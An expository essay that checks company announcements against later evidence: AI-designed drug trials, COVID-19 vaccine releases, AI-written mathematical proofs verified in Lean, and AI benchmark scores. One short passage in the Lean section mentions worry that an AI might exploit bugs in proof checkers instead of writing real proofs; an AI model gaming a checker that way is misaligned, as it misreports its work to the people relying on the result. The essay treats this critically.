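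The Phase IIa trial, a small, early kind of Phase II, enrolled 71 patients in China. Insilico announced the results twice in the autumn of 2024, first in general terms and then, in November, with figures. BioSpace reported the November announcement under the headline *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, but there was only one trial. The November release has the same registration number as the earlier one, which Qiming Venture Partners, an investor in Insilico, had posted on its website.

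In its November release (Insilico Medicine, 2024), the company reported patients' forced vital capacity, which is how much air they could breathe out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo had lost 62.3. The trial's lead investigator said in the release that the drug might "stop or even reverse" the disease. However, the trial's main outcome in the register was the share of patients with side effects, and Fierce Biotech pointed out in *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* that the company had not given that figure.

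*Nature Medicine* published the trial in June 2025. The reported gain was still 98.4 millilitres, but the reported loss on placebo had fallen from 62.3 millilitres to 20.3, which cut the difference between the groups from 161 millilitres to 119.

*AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico's researchers, does not mention the change, but it reports an extra analysis that left out one of the 17 placebo patients, whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 millilitres between two measurements before treatment. For the average to move from −62.3 in 16 patients to −20.3 in 17, the added patient must have gained about 650 millilitres, so the November figure may have left this patient out. Doing so could be reasonable because the starting measurement was doubtful, but readers of the release should have known how much the result depended on one person.

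The difference between the groups is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the average change was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 on placebo. Combining the two gives a range of roughly −11 to 249 millilitres for the difference, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug has no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 millilitres as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that number is the average change from the patients' own starting point.

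The published paper also included the missing safety data. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), 83.3% of patients on the highest dose had at least one side effect or other medical problem during treatment, compared with 70.6% on placebo. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious problems, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. With groups this small, chance could explain both differences. Insilico's release highlighted improved scores on a cough questionnaire, but the researchers called the quality-of-life data as a whole "largely inconclusive".

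In September 2026, *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) based its claim on six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's age from proteins. A younger estimate could mean that ageing has slowed, or only that the drug has changed some of the proteins the models use. The company had also used ageing clocks to help choose TNIK as a target, so it would not be very surprising if blocking TNIK changed their estimates.

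Two days later, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in Phase III. The trial is expected to enrol 320 patients across China for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. Its main outcome is how fast patients lose lung capacity over the year, Respiratory Therapy reports, so this time the registered outcome measures whether the drug works. A smaller US trial would test whether the result holds outside China. Insilico was already recruiting for it in November 2024, but in June 2026 *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* still described it as a future study.

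Drugs for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis have often failed after promising Phase II results. Pamrevlumab, which was developed without AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase II trial of 103 patients, then failed in a Phase III trial of 356 in 2023. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced mixed Phase III results for admilparant in about 1,255 patients with the disease. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that the 60-milligram dose worked significantly better than placebo but the 120-milligram dose did not, and that the company did not say how large either effect was. Insilico did report the size of rentosertib's effect, but its claim that the drug improves lung function is unresolved.

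### Zasocitinib and how much credit AI deserves

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought it for $4 billion up front. In June 2026, Takeda announced that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

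In results presented that autumn, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. Stein Gold led the trial, so this is not an independent check. The FDA is reviewing Takeda's data and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

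AI did not find zasocitinib's target, though the drug often appears on lists of AI-discovered drugs. It blocks TYK2, the same protein that Sotyktu, a pill on sale since 2022, blocks. The hard part was designing a molecule that blocks TYK2 without affecting closely related proteins, and Stein Gold attributes the better results partly to this selectivity. Schrödinger's software helped by using the physics of the atoms to calculate how tightly each candidate would bind. Machine learning then extended those calculations to more candidates than the software could simulate in full.

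For cancer drugs, Stańczak and Niazi distinguish what classical computation and laboratory work achieved, what machine learning demonstrably contributed, and what is so far only promised for generative AI. By that standard, zasocitinib is mainly a success for physics-based computation, with some help from machine learning. Such classifications have a large effect on success rates when the sample is small. Reclassifying a single success would lower the Phase II rate from 40% (4 of 10) to 33% (3 of 9).

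### Three stopped programmes and a repurposed arthritis drug

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, announced DSP-1181, intended to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They said that finding it had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase I because the results did not meet its criteria. The drug did enter trials, as announced, but entering trials was not evidence that it worked.

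BenevolentAI's lead drug, BEN-2293, was an ointment for eczema. In April 2023 the company reported that a Phase IIa trial of 91 patients had met its main goal, safety, but that the drug had not reduced itching or inflammation. The company then cut about half its staff.

REC-994 is the closest parallel to rentosertib. Recursion, a company in Utah, used AI to analyse images of cells and concluded that this known compound might treat a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. In September 2024 it announced that a Phase II trial of 62 patients had met its primary endpoint. The endpoint was again safety, so meeting it was not evidence that the drug helped patients. Recursion also reported encouraging trends in brain scans at the higher dose, but these did not persist with longer follow-up, and it stopped the programme in May 2025.

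Most drugs fail in any case, so these failures don't show that AI is bad at finding drugs. BenevolentAI also had one clear success. In February 2020 its researchers used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill, in a letter to *The Lancet*. In a later trial led by the University of Oxford rather than BenevolentAI, about half of more than 8,000 hospital patients received baricitinib. Of those who received it, 12% died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The FDA approved this use in 2022.

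| Drug | What the company announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | First AI-designed drug in human trials (2020) | Stopped after Phase I |
| Baricitinib | An existing arthritis drug might help against COVID-19 (2020) | Reduced deaths in a large independent trial |
| BEN-2293 | AI-discovered treatment for eczema | Safe but ineffective in Phase IIa (2023) |
| REC-994 | Encouraging trends in brain scans (2024) | Trends disappeared, and the company stopped the programme (2025) |
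| Rentosertib | Lung capacity improved in 12 weeks (2024) | Smaller difference from placebo in the published paper, and Phase III began in 2026 |
| Zasocitinib | Better than a rival psoriasis pill (2026) | FDA decision due in March 2027 |

### Pfizer and BioNTech's press release

On 9 November 2020 Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced by press release that their COVID-19 vaccine was more than 90% effective. There was no paper, and the release contained hardly any data. The estimate came from 94 cases of the disease in a trial of more than 43,000 people, about half of whom had received a placebo. Nine days later the companies gave the final count of 170 cases, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were about the same size, anyone could work out the efficacy:

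**1 − (8 ÷ 162) = 95%**

The announced result held up. FDA reviewers, who had the companies' data, reached the same result on 8 December. Two days later, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial with the same case counts and efficacy, and an uncertainty range of 90.3% to 97.6% for the efficacy.

The companies had given up most of their chances to choose a flattering result. The trial was publicly registered, and in September Pfizer had published the full protocol, or detailed plan. It defined a case as symptoms plus a positive test at least seven days after the second dose, and it set the numbers of cases at which the results would be analysed. The company's staff running the trial could not see who had received the vaccine, though an outside monitoring board could. Pfizer therefore could not watch the results week by week and stop when they looked best.

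Pfizer and BioNTech changed the analysis plan during their COVID-19 vaccine trial. The protocol called for a first analysis at 32 cases, but the companies dropped it after talks with the FDA, and there were 94 cases by the time the data monitoring board reviewed the results. The protocol was public, so outsiders could see the change. They could also see that it did not make success easier, because chance has less effect on a result based on more cases.

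The claim was also narrower than many people remember, covering only illness with symptoms soon after vaccination. In the same trial, efficacy fell to about 84% between four and six months after the second dose, and later variants reduced it further. These declines don't contradict what the companies announced in November 2020, but they show that a sound result may not hold under conditions the trial didn't test.

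### AstraZeneca's changing figures

On 23 November 2020, AstraZeneca announced that the Covid-19 vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford had an average efficacy of 70%, based on 131 cases in Britain and Brazil. That average combined 62% efficacy in people who had received two full doses with 90% in a smaller group who had received a half dose followed by a full one.

AstraZeneca did not say in the release that the half dose resulted from a discrepancy in measuring the vaccine's strength, or that nobody in that group was over 55. The 90% figure was based on 33 cases, 3 of them among vaccinated people, and the published margin of error ran from 67% to 97%. By February 2021 the researchers had more cases, and the figure for the half-dose group had fallen to 81%, while the 62% figure had barely changed. They also found that the vaccine worked better with a longer gap between doses,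 which could account for much of the difference between the groups.

| Announcement | Efficacy announced | Cases | Efficacy in later publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech, 18 November 2020 | 95% | 170 | 95% |
| Moderna, 16 November 2020 | 94.5% | 95 | 94.1% |
| AstraZeneca, 23 November 2020, two full doses | 62% | 98 | 63% |
| AstraZeneca, 23 November 2020, half dose then full dose | 90% | 33 | 81% |
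| AstraZeneca, 22 March 2021, trial mainly in the United States | 79% | 141 | 74% |

In 2020, AstraZeneca had also registered its trials and had an outside monitoring board. But it combined results from trials with different designs, and its best figure came from a group that existed only because of the dosing discrepancy. A protocol is most useful to readers when the company's headline figure is the result the trial was designed to measure.

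In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had an efficacy of 79% in a new trial of more than 32,000 people. This figure came from a planned analysis of cases up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board had seen later cases, which put the efficacy between 69% and 74%, and it complained to the company and to US health officials. Within a day, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases publicly warned that the company might have used outdated information. Two days later, AstraZeneca issued a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The paper published in September reported 74%.

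The vaccine worked, and AstraZeneca's figure was off by only a few percentage points, well within the margin of error. Outsiders learned of the mistake quickly because people outside the company had already seen the newer data. When Microsoft announced its topological qubits and Google DeepMind announced its crystals, nobody was in a similar position to correct them the next day.

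## Mathematical results that anyone can check

Outsiders can often check a company's mathematical claim as soon as it is announced, because the announcement can include everything they need and checking often takes far less work than the discovery did. The main mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026 have held up, and some were confirmed within a day. But companies usually also make claims that go beyond the result itself, and those are harder to check.

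### Factoring

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 does. This difference in effort grows enormously as the numbers get longer. RSA encryption depends on it, because anyone may know the long number used to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows its two prime factors can decrypt the message. In 1991 the company behind RSA began publishing such numbers and challenging people to factor them.

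The factoring record stood at 829 bits (250 digits) from February 2020 until September 2026, when it fell twice in 16 days. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition used Devin, the company's AI coding agent, to factor RSA-260 (862 bits). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI model, to factor RSA-896 (896 bits, or 270 digits). PostQuantum reported that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used idle machines.

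PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives the larger factor of the challenge number RSA-260. A computer can divide RSA-260 by this factor in a fraction of a second, and a person could check the product of the two factors by hand with about 17,000 single-digit multiplications.

Weis also said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. This is plausible, because by the usual formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. But it is a forecast, and nobody can confirm it by multiplying the factors of RSA-896.

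### What Lean checks, and what people must check

Most theorems have no such shortcut. Specialists have to follow the whole proof, which can take months, and they may still miss an error. In formal verification, a computer does this checking. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, breaking it down until every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. A proof that passes is equally certain whether it came from an AI that often makes mistakes or a careful professor.

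Until recently, formalising a proof so that a computer could check it was too laborious for most mathematicians. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

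A person must still check that the formal statement means what the theorem says. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

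An expert can easily read a short statement built from standard definitions, but some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of them. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, which describe the "sporadic" groups.

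Sometimes the code doesn't contain the announced theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, though a reader could easily assume it did.

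Lean's software can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its reliability.

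Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check a result before they announce it. That September, Tristan Buckmaster released three results on the equations of fluid flow and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the zeros except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his own website that he and Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no readable proof. His attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the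 Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

*Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Alpöge could not have worded the formal statement to suit his proof, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. The statement is only two lines long, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

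*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a log of the first day's checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the complete 62-gigabyte proof in 28 minutes, and Breitner's checker accepted it in just over three minutes. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran these checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, so his log alone would not be fully independent. But the files are public, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same output.

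The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. They had used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

Romero collected reactions from mathematicians, many of whom disliked how the proof was released. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written a readable account first. James Maynard was more enthusiastic and said that the proof, once understood, could be among the greatest results in mathematics. The critics are right that a proof should explain why something is true. This one doesn't yet, so mathematicians can't learn much from it, though they can safely rely on the theorem.

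### Three other proofs

OpenAI announced its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is that waves cannot stay very sharply focused for long. The proof works in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle to face every direction. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained its proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

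OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. It also announced a computer science result with a Lean proof, and a theoretical physics result that it asked experts, including a Nobel laureate, to review. Readers could therefore be much surer of two of the day's results than of the physics result.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The theorem therefore rules out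 every fast method based on these operations, including undiscovered ones, whereas a better classical algorithm could always overturn Google's quantum speed claims.

Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

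Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, posted on 2 December, is five pages long and signed by Claude. The problem concerns linear operators, which stretch, rotate or otherwise transform a space. In ordinary complex space of two or more dimensions, every such operator maps some smaller subspace into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, and the paper constructs an operator for which it is not. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checkers. A 2023 preprint by the mathematician Per Enflo gave the opposite answer but never won general acceptance. Formal checking settled the question much faster, and specialists can also follow the reasoning in the paper itself.

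### Four claims in one announcement

A company that announces an AI proof often claims that the result is true and new, that the AI found it without help, and that the method succeeds often. Checking the proof can only show whether the result is true.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems left by Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that solved them. This is useful, but the solutions were not new. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Lean could not have caught this mistake, because the solutions were correct.

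Outsiders mostly have to rely on the people who ran an AI to know whether it worked without help. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so by his account the proof was joint work. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those results, and nobody outside the company could rerun the unreleased model.

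### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported the total number of problems attempted, not just the successes. They gave a Google DeepMind system 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself, and mathematicians then graded those that passed.

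| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Solutions that passed the AI's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Solutions clear enough to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

More than two-thirds of the graded solutions that passed the AI's own check were wrong. Another 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Misreading a problem this way is the same kind of error as writing a bad Lean statement, and a computer check would have passed those 50 proofs.

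Eight of the 13 that remained already had solutions in the literature. In some cases the AI had pointed to the paper, and in others it had worked out a solution that people later found in print. The researchers warned that an AI can also reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it, which makes novelty hard to establish. A companion paper reports four new solutions instead of five.

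Google DeepMind's researchers published every stage of their work, so readers can see that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts produced something new. The company could truthfully have announced only the 63 correct proofs or the 13 solved problems. The researchers also concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

### The denominator for OpenAI's October release

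The rate was much higher ten months later, on a different set of problems. OpenAI's 722 papers address 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model tried, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried. Most of the other results were special cases. The paper describes the problems as major, so even 6% is remarkable. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. A different choice of problems could explain the drop.

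Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error. They are fewer than 1% of the papers without Lean code, but the count could rise, because few people could have read hundreds of long papers closely in the five weeks before he wrote. An error in one paper could also invalidate results in others that rely on it. The proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and his co-authors wrote.

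### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians tried to stop companies from choosing the problems used to test their AIs. Their test, First Proof, consisted of ten questions from their own research that they had solved but whose answers they had not published, so an AI could not simply look them up. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could attempt the questions. Because the full list of questions was public, a company that took part could not leave out the ones it failed without others noticing.

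OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and initially thought six were probably right, but changed its mind about one of them after others examined it. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six of its system's solutions correct, though they disagreed about one. Both companies submitted proofs in ordinary language, so people had to judge whether the proofs were correct.

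OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had suggested strategies for some questions and had picked the best of several attempts for some. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do alone. With only ten questions, a score of six is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

### Mathematicians' objections and the companies' replies

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 open problems. It did not publish the proofs, so nobody could check them. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), who had also helped to organise First Proof, writes that the group's nine members are unpaid and have signed nothing that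 limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release mathematical results produced by AI and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) argues that authors should understand, verify and take responsibility for their proofs. It also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

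OpenAI accepted some of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the October release, it promised better citations and explanations in future papers. It had also published the number of problems tried, an estimate of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it said it needed to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model.

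Mathematicians also disagree with AI enthusiasts about how fast to formalise the subject. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but warn that rushing would probably do lasting damage. At a Harvard meeting that October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the libraries of definitions (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). Expert guidance matters because a proof can't be more trustworthy than the definitions in its statement.

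Anyone can check a Lean proof without access to the model that wrote it, so the request to stop testing private models is harder to justify if the only concern is whether the results are true. The case for the request is stronger when the claims are about the model itself, because outsiders cannot measure how often it succeeds or how much help it needs until they can give it their own problems.

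## AI test scores checked by outsiders

AI companies usually support claims about their models' abilities with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. Outsiders who repeat a benchmark often get a different score, even when nobody has made a mistake, because the score depends on much more than the model.

### What a score depends on besides the model

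A model can score much higher with better tools, for instance to run code or keep notes. The software that provides these tools is called a harness or scaffold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, ran it with its standard harness, and 99.9% when the foundation used a more powerful one.

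A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 hardest problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same 6 each time. Counting every problem it solved at least once raises the total to 8 (17%).

The tester also chooses the prompt and the computing budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* prints the full prompt, which states how much the model may write before it has to answer. In November 2025, Epoch raised that limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Technical problems during outside testing can also lower a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 hardest problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those as wrong.

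Finally, a model may have seen the questions, or even the answers, during training.

A score is inflated if it would fall on new questions under the same test conditions. An accurate score can still mean less than the headline suggests, for example if it came from a version of the model that customers cannot use.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP

AlphaFold 2 is probably the strongest AI success that outsiders have tested. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The company announced the result on 30 November 2020, but the evidence came from a contest that other people ran.

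The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before publishing the shape. Entrants see only the sequence and typically have up to three weeks to submit predictions. They can submit five per protein but must name a first choice, which counts for the main ranking. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shape without knowing who made them.

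The assessors lay each prediction over the real shape and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The main score is the average of the four percentages:

**GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4**

The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all proteins and 87 in the hardest category. Its typical error in a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant.

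CASP's design removes most selection effects. AlphaFold could not have learned the answers in training, because nobody had published them. The organisers chose the proteins, so DeepMind could not pick easy ones. DeepMind could try as many versions of its system as it liked, but without the answers it could not select the one that happened to score best. CASP also publishes every group's results, including poor ones.

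CASP did not limit computing power, and DeepMind entered the category that allows people to intervene. Its researchers later reported that an improved version of the system did equally well without human help. CASP also uses only proteins whose shape a laboratory can measure, so its results provide little evidence about proteins with no fixed shape.

AlphaFold's result has held up. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021, and biologists have since used them on their own proteins. In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps of 102 crystals. Many predictions matched remarkably well, but some parts with very high confidence scores were wrong, and the researchers advised treating predictions as hypotheses. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, according to Stanford HAI's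 *AI Index Report 2026*.

In its headline, DeepMind claimed more than the score supported, calling AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The contest tested predictions of a protein's final shape, not whether AlphaFold could explain how a protein folds or how its shape changes when a drug binds to it.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every other available model scored less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch published its result on 18 April, within days of the release.

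The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, which puts the standard error of the difference under 4 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems differed in difficulty.

The released o3 was also a different model from the earlier version, and every released version was smaller, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own puzzles. The foundation found that the released model did significantly worse on those puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI replied that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so some scores might differ. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

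The claim about o3 has therefore been narrowed. The released model scored about 10%, and the 25% came from a test OpenAI ran without Epoch's involvement. Chen mentioned the computing settings, so the 25% may well have been right, but customers could learn little from it about the product they would get four months later.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, so some people suspected that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

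Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* looks for such an advantage in a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, by comparing its scores on the two groups of problems. In the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest set, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. This is mildly reassuring, but the main set contained only 53 held-back problems, too few to reveal an advantage much smaller than 15 points.

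### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site, run by LMArena, turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Publishing only the best score can overstate a model's ability, because the top score may be partly due to luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

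Singh and colleagues also submitted two copies of the same model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model they submitted scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference in their scores was only noise. That is true but does not answer the criticism. If noise alone can move a model four places, a company that can submit many versions and keep the highest-scoring one has an advantage.

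LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper, and at about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that they depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new votes come in.

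These estimates are fairly easy to reconcile. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high. With enough votes to halve the standard error, the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high, which matches LMArena's figure. A larger gain has to come from real differences between versions, and choosing a better version is fair if the company then releases it.

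The Llama 4 model near the top of the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version to developers, and it ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. New votes on the experimental version cannot correct this problem, because they don't measure the released one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta had denied artificially boosting its scores.

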